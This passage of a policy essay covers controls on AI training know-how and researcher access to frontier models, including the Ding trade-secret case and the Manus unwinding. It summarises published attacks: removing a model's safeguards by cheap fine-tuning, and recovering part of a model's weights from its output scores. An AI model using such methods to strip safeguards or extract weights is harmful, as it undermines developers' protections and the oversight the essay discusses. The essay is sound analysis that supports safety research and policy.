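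| Laboratory | Help with published methods | Unpublished American recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Army laboratory on no list, training a general language model | No licence | No licence unless BIS has given notice |
| Army laboratory on the Entity List, training the same model | No licence | Licence |
| Laboratory training a model to guide a long-range missile | Licence | Licence |
| Military-intelligence laboratory | Licence | Licence |

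The Entity List makes a difference only for the secret training recipe, because it restricts transfers of items, including unlisted technology, but not general services. An engineer who brings only skill and public papers can therefore help a listed army laboratory with a general model. In 2024, BIS proposed an extension to ordinary military users that would close this gap.

Extending these rules has a precedent. In October 2022, as CSET recounts, BIS required a licence for Americans to support advanced chip production in China. Within days the Dutch equipment maker ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers there. The rule was easy to apply because chip factories are few and hard to disguise. A similar rule for training runs would be harder to apply, because an engineer can advise by video call and a front company can pose as the client. But months of such work leave a record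 of messages and payments, and an engineer who sees the client's data has a better chance than a chip seller of noticing who the client is.

### Secrecy and the Ding case

Companies protect their methods mainly by keeping them secret. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) gave no details of the model's architecture, training compute, data or training method, citing competition and safety.

Secrecy depends on employees. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The documents described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. According to the 2024 indictment, Google found the uploads only in late December 2023, after learning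 that Ding had presented himself as the head of his own start-up at an investor event in Beijing.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. His lawyer had argued in closing that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026). On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He let the theft counts stand, though he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

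Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports that Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, and nearly $190,000 in restitution. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his start-up and four entities belonging to the investment group MiraclePlus. He was already appealing by then, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

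Trade-secret law avoided the problem of description, because Google didn't have to publish a definition of its secrets beforehand and prosecutors could show a jury particular documents afterwards. The law can also protect knowledge of what doesn't work. But it only applies if the owner objects, so a company that willingly sells its recipe to a foreign army commits no theft. Ding also left files behind, and prosecutors would have had a much weaker case if he had memorised the useful parts instead.

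The failed espionage counts also suggest that conduct-based controls could be hard to enforce. Under a rule against helping military users, prosecutors would have to prove that the engineer knew who the user was, which is easier if the law names the user.

### China restricts the people

China has gone further in controlling the people who have the knowledge. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. The report relied on anonymous sources, and Reuters couldn't immediately verify it.

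From 1 July, newly published rules on overseas investment restricted sending technical staff abroad, or giving guidance or training across borders, in connection with prohibited exports, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. Since 15 September, Chinese authorities have also been able to bar citizens from leaving if they break technology-export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) cites the internet regulator's assurance that ordinary travellers aren't the target. A Taiwanese official quoted in Reuters' *China's new tech, national security exit rules take effect* (2026) said the rules "legalise" practices that previously had no legal basis. The exit rules apply to people who have broken the law, whereas the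 approvals reported in May apply to anyone whose work officials consider important. No end to those approvals has been reported.

The best-documented case is Manus, a developer of AI agents founded in Wuhan and Beijing. It moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and Meta bought it that December for about $2 billion. Chinese officials began a review and, according to Fortune (2026), noted that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology. In March 2026 they barred two co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China (The Next Web, *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*, 2026). On 27 April China's planning agency issued a one-sentence order, without reasons, for the parties to undo the deal.

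The agency used its rules on foreign investment. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) says that officials had also considered technology export controls, but that these gave them no power to reverse a change of ownership. Manus announced in August that it was becoming independent again. The Financial Times then reported that China planned to lift the travel ban. Xiao had told staff he would soon return to Singapore, according to an account of that report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*. By early September the founders were back in control, but the final ownership was still unsettled and Tencent was in talks to become the largest shareholder. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Deal* (2026) covers the separation.

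The order recovered the company but probably not all of the know-how. Meta had owned Manus for four months and integrated its operations, and Meta's engineers can't return what they learned.

### Publication and hiring

Training methods spread largely through papers and job changes, so a control that kept them from rival companies would have to restrict both. BIS would need to override the exclusions for published information and fundamental research. It would also need to apply the deemed-export rule to general know-how, which would affect a large part of the workforce. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States. Many are exempt because they are U.S. citizens or permanent residents, but employers would still have to check everyone. If other countries copied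 the policy, American developers would also lose access to methods like those DeepSeek and Moonshot now publish.

The objection is therefore persuasive against a broad list entry, including the know-how entries in China's draft if officials apply them to ordinary engineering skill. It is much weaker against a ban on assisting named military users, which would still let Jordan publish Muon and let a laboratory hire whoever it liked. A professor who receives detailed questions from a stranger could look up the stranger's employer before answering.

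Such a ban would not slow DeepSeek or Moonshot, and a military laboratory could still read their papers or hire a civilian company to help. But papers are a poor substitute for help from someone who has rescued a failing training run, and the ban would make that help harder to get. A government that also wants to slow commercial rivals will probably do better by controlling chips and helping its own companies guard their files than by putting training methods on a control list.

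## Which design suits researcher access to frontier systems?

A developer that hosts its own model can give each account a different level of access, and researchers' needs vary. A sociologist studying how students use chatbots can manage with an ordinary account, but someone studying why a model deceives people may need to examine its internal workings.

### What each level reveals

| Level of access | What the user gets | Main danger | Can the owner take it back? |
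|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Answers that pass the safeguards | Distillation by mass querying | Yes, except for answers already given |
| Queries with reduced safeguards | Answers the safeguards would block, such as working exploits | Attacks on other people's systems | Yes, except for answers already given |
| Fine-tuning a hosted model | A model that behaves differently | Loss of the model's own refusals | Yes, except for answers already given |
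| Inspection of internal activity | Numbers the model computes on the way to an answer | Better distillation, and recovery of some weights | Yes, except for recorded data |
| Possession of weights | The whole model | All of the above, out of the developer's sight | No |

Reducing a model's safeguards changes what it will do without revealing more about how the developer built it. According to Anthropic, anyone can use its public models to review code or find flaws in their own programs, but its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis and tests of whether an exploit works. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* describes an OpenAI model that refuses less security work and can analyse a compiled program without its source code, both of which would also be useful to attackers.

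Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through the company's public interface, for less than $0.20. The model then followed nearly any harmful instruction. Developers have since added checks, but a company that vets people before giving them a model with reduced safeguards may be wasting its effort if it lets anyone fine-tune the same model.

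Internal activity can give away part of the weights. In its last step, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary:

*z* = *Wx*

where *x* is an internal vector and *W* is a matrix of weights with one row per token. If *x* has 4,000 entries and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the 100,000 scores can vary in only 4,000 independent directions. A user who collects slightly more than 4,000 full sets of scores can work out the length of *x*, and can recover *W* up to a change of coordinates. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) did this to two small OpenAI models for under $20 in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, using an ordinary interface that exposed some of the scores. *W* is a small part of a large model, but a researcher who can record activity at every layer sees far more than they did.

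### Deciding by nationality

Suppose an Indian citizen is writing a doctoral thesis in Toronto on how safeguards fail. She wants to run the same attacks on a model with its classifiers on and then off, to see how much protection comes from the model's own training. She needs access to the model with reduced safeguards, but she doesn't need to fine-tune it or have its weights.

Under the Commerce Department's letter of 12 June 2026, Anthropic would have needed a licence to give her or her Canadian supervisor any access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. A rule that exempted friendly countries would first need a way to determine which country she belongs to. Under the American deemed-export rules, she would count as Canadian once she became a permanent resident of Canada.

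Under Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme, citizenship alone determines who is checked. Foreign students and researchers in sensitive subjects, including AI, need a certificate before they start work at a British university, but citizens of the European Union, the United States, Canada and a few other countries are exempt. If the student moved from Toronto to Edinburgh, she would need a certificate that a Canadian classmate would not. Officials then assess each applicant individually, including the research proposal, funding and referees. The Foreign Office has told applicants to allow at least 30 working days.

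The scheme rejected 1,104 scientists and postgraduates of all nationalities in 2022, up from 128 in 2020 and 13 in 2016, according to Foreign Office figures that the Guardian published in 2023. Part of the rise came from extending the scheme to researchers in 2021. The figures don't show how many of those rejected would have passed anything on, which is hard to find out because they never came.

The same approach would be damaging in the United States, where many AI researchers come from abroad. Foreign students on temporary visas earned about three in five American doctorates in computer and information science in the early 2020s. MacroPolo's count of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 implies that over 60% had taken their first degree abroad, though many have since become citizens or permanent residents. Figures for individual laboratories are poor. A leaked list of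 44 people on Meta's superintelligence team in July 2025 described 75% as first-generation immigrants and half as coming from China, but Meta didn't confirm it, and some of the immigrants may hold American passports. Rozenshtein expects that a lasting control on foreign staff would make it very hard for American laboratories to recruit the people they depend on.

The best argument for considering nationality is that some states can compel their citizens. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and officials can pressure relatives at home. An honest applicant may be unable to refuse, and a supervisor's reference will not reveal that in advance.

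But this argument is about particular states, so it gives no reason to refuse an Indian or a Norwegian just for being foreign to the United States. It also covers people whom a nationality test would miss, since a naturalised American can have parents in Shanghai, and a foreign intelligence service can pay someone with no family ties to its country. Japan's test, which is based on who employs, funds or instructs a person, addresses the worry more directly.

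How much the risk of state coercion matters depends on what the researcher could hand over. A government that wants answers from a public model can open an account under a false name more easily than it can coerce a student, but it could get a model's weights by coercing one person with access to them. Citizenship of a state that uses such coercion is therefore a fair reason to check a researcher more closely at the top levels of access, but not to refuse ordinary queries.

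### Naming institutions

BIS has approved whole organisations since 2007 through its validated end-user scheme. A company in an eligible country such as China or India applies once, and if it is approved, exporters can send it specified items without a licence for each shipment. The departments on the reviewing committee must all agree to admit a company, but a majority can remove one. They have 30 days to decide on a complete application. BIS approved five companies in China in the first round.

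Validated end-user status saves a lot of paperwork. When BIS withdrew it from Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese plants in 2025, it expected about 1,000 extra licence applications a year. The withdrawal also showed that BIS can revoke approval for policy reasons, even when nobody has diverted anything.

The partner lists for Mythos followed the same idea. About 200 organisations had the early Mythos Preview, according to Outlook Business. The organisations on the Commerce Department's list of 26 June were all American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The exemption also covered their foreign employees, so an Indian engineer at a listed company could use Mythos 5, but a Canadian professor in Toronto could not.

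The student would have been refused too, however good her project was. Even if her university had been on the list, she might not have qualified, because the exemption was for employees and a doctoral student may not be one. Institutional lists suit work that needs a secure building and trained staff, but they are a much worse way to identify capable people in unlisted departments.

### Testers abroad

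Government evaluators are the easiest foreign institutions to approve. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous capabilities, which requires deeper access than customers get. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given British and American government testers versions of its models with and without safeguards, along with internal data on how the classifiers scored requests. The student's experiment also requires comparing models with and without safeguards.

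AISI had already tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 when the June order arrived. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister confirmed this and said both models were now unavailable worldwide. The order applied to AISI's staff because they are foreign persons, and Chatham House includes foreign safety institutes among those whose access the United States restricted. AISI therefore almost certainly lost both models for part of June. Some early users kept the older Preview, which AISI had evaluated in April, so AISI may have kept it too. The Next Web reported that someone close to Trump had told the Telegraph that Britain would get no exemption.

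AISI's next loss was more damaging because it missed the tests before release. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute first. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says this was the first time a major model had been kept from AISI before launch. The European Union's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 that month, after months of talks, but had no access to 5.1.

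Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them (summarised in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official said this was "because they're American companies". By 11 October the administration had reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report covered in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

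It is reasonable for the United States to want to test first if the models might expose flaws in its government systems. But its testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is smaller than AISI, with roughly 30 staff and about a tenth of AISI's spending, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). If AISI has to wait for that office, a dangerous flaw may go unnoticed for longer, including in the United States. The September request also gave AISI no criteria to meet and no licence to apply for. An agreement that named AISI as an approved tester, with conditions on how it stores results, would have been more useful to both governments.

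### Vetting the person

OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and in April announced plans to expand it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what the models can do to verifying who gets sensitive capabilities. OpenAI checks users' identities and then monitors their use.

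Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program now has three tiers. Organisations using its API or enterprise plan can apply for any tier, while ordinary subscribers can get Defense Access. AppSec Santa (2026) includes an account from an applicant who was approved about three hours after being blocked, whereas BIS takes an average of 62 days to process a licence application. The applicant thought that published work linked to a known organisation had been decisive. This is only one case, and neither company seems to publish how many applicants it refuses or how long applicants wait.

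This is the first design under which the student's own record matters. If she has reported flaws to software companies and her university applies as an organisation, she probably has a good chance. If she is in her first year with nothing published, she may be hard to distinguish from an impostor. Her project may also suit the application form poorly, because these programmes are for people who defend software, and she wants to attack the model.

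Developers learn little from vetting about what researchers will do afterwards. A sincere researcher can change employer, lose a laptop or come under pressure from a government. The developer therefore has to repeat the checks and monitor how researchers use their access.

### Watching the use

With monitoring, the developer doesn't have to predict who is dangerous. The student could start at once, and the developer would step in if her account began probing a hospital's network. Anthropic published an earlier version of the verification programme's terms that required participants to let the company retain their data, which makes this kind of monitoring possible.

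A researcher who tests safeguards does ordinary work that looks like an attack. She will send thousands of prompts designed to defeat safeguards, and an automated system may close her account in the first week. If she registers her plan beforehand, a reviewer can compare her prompts with it. The developer still can't see whether she uses an exploit elsewhere, and she may not want the developer reading her unpublished findings about its failures.

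Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, objects that once regulators care about use more than possession, companies have to watch users and judge their intentions, and so become "de facto gatekeepers". Companies know the technology better than officials do, but their commercial interests differ from the public's.

For research on model security, the conflict is worse than Reddie's general account suggests, because the company would be deciding who may look for embarrassing faults in its own product. It could turn down a critic on security grounds, and outsiders could not check the reason. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that companies' terms and account suspensions already discouraged independent testing. It proposed that developers promise not to sue or suspend researchers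 who work in good faith, and let independent bodies such as universities help decide who qualifies.

Some gatekeeping by companies is unavoidable, since they run the servers and export law has long made sellers judge their buyers. Government decisions can be arbitrary too, as the June letter and the September request showed. The student needs published criteria, a deadline, reasons for a refusal and somebody outside the company who can overturn it. Rasser's proposal for an independent agency would help make government decisions less arbitrary by requiring written findings and matching the remedy to the risk. A narrow bypass would lead to a patch and monitoring, and a moderate risk to narrower access and more logging.

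None of the four designs suits every level of access. Monitoring with volume limits is enough for ordinary queries. If researchers need reduced safeguards, the developer should vet each person and log the work. The same applies to fine-tuning whenever it can remove a model's refusals. Researchers who need to inspect a model's internal activity extensively should also work through an approved institution, where they can analyse the data on controlled machines and take away only their results. Model weights should be on a control list, with conditions on how they are stored.

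Under that arrangement, once somebody had checked her identity and her work, the student could use the model with its classifiers switched off for a registered project on a logged account. Her Indian citizenship would make no difference. If she later asked to record the model's internal activity, her university would also have to qualify, and a colleague from a state that can compel its citizens to cooperate could expect more questions about funding and obligations before getting the same access.
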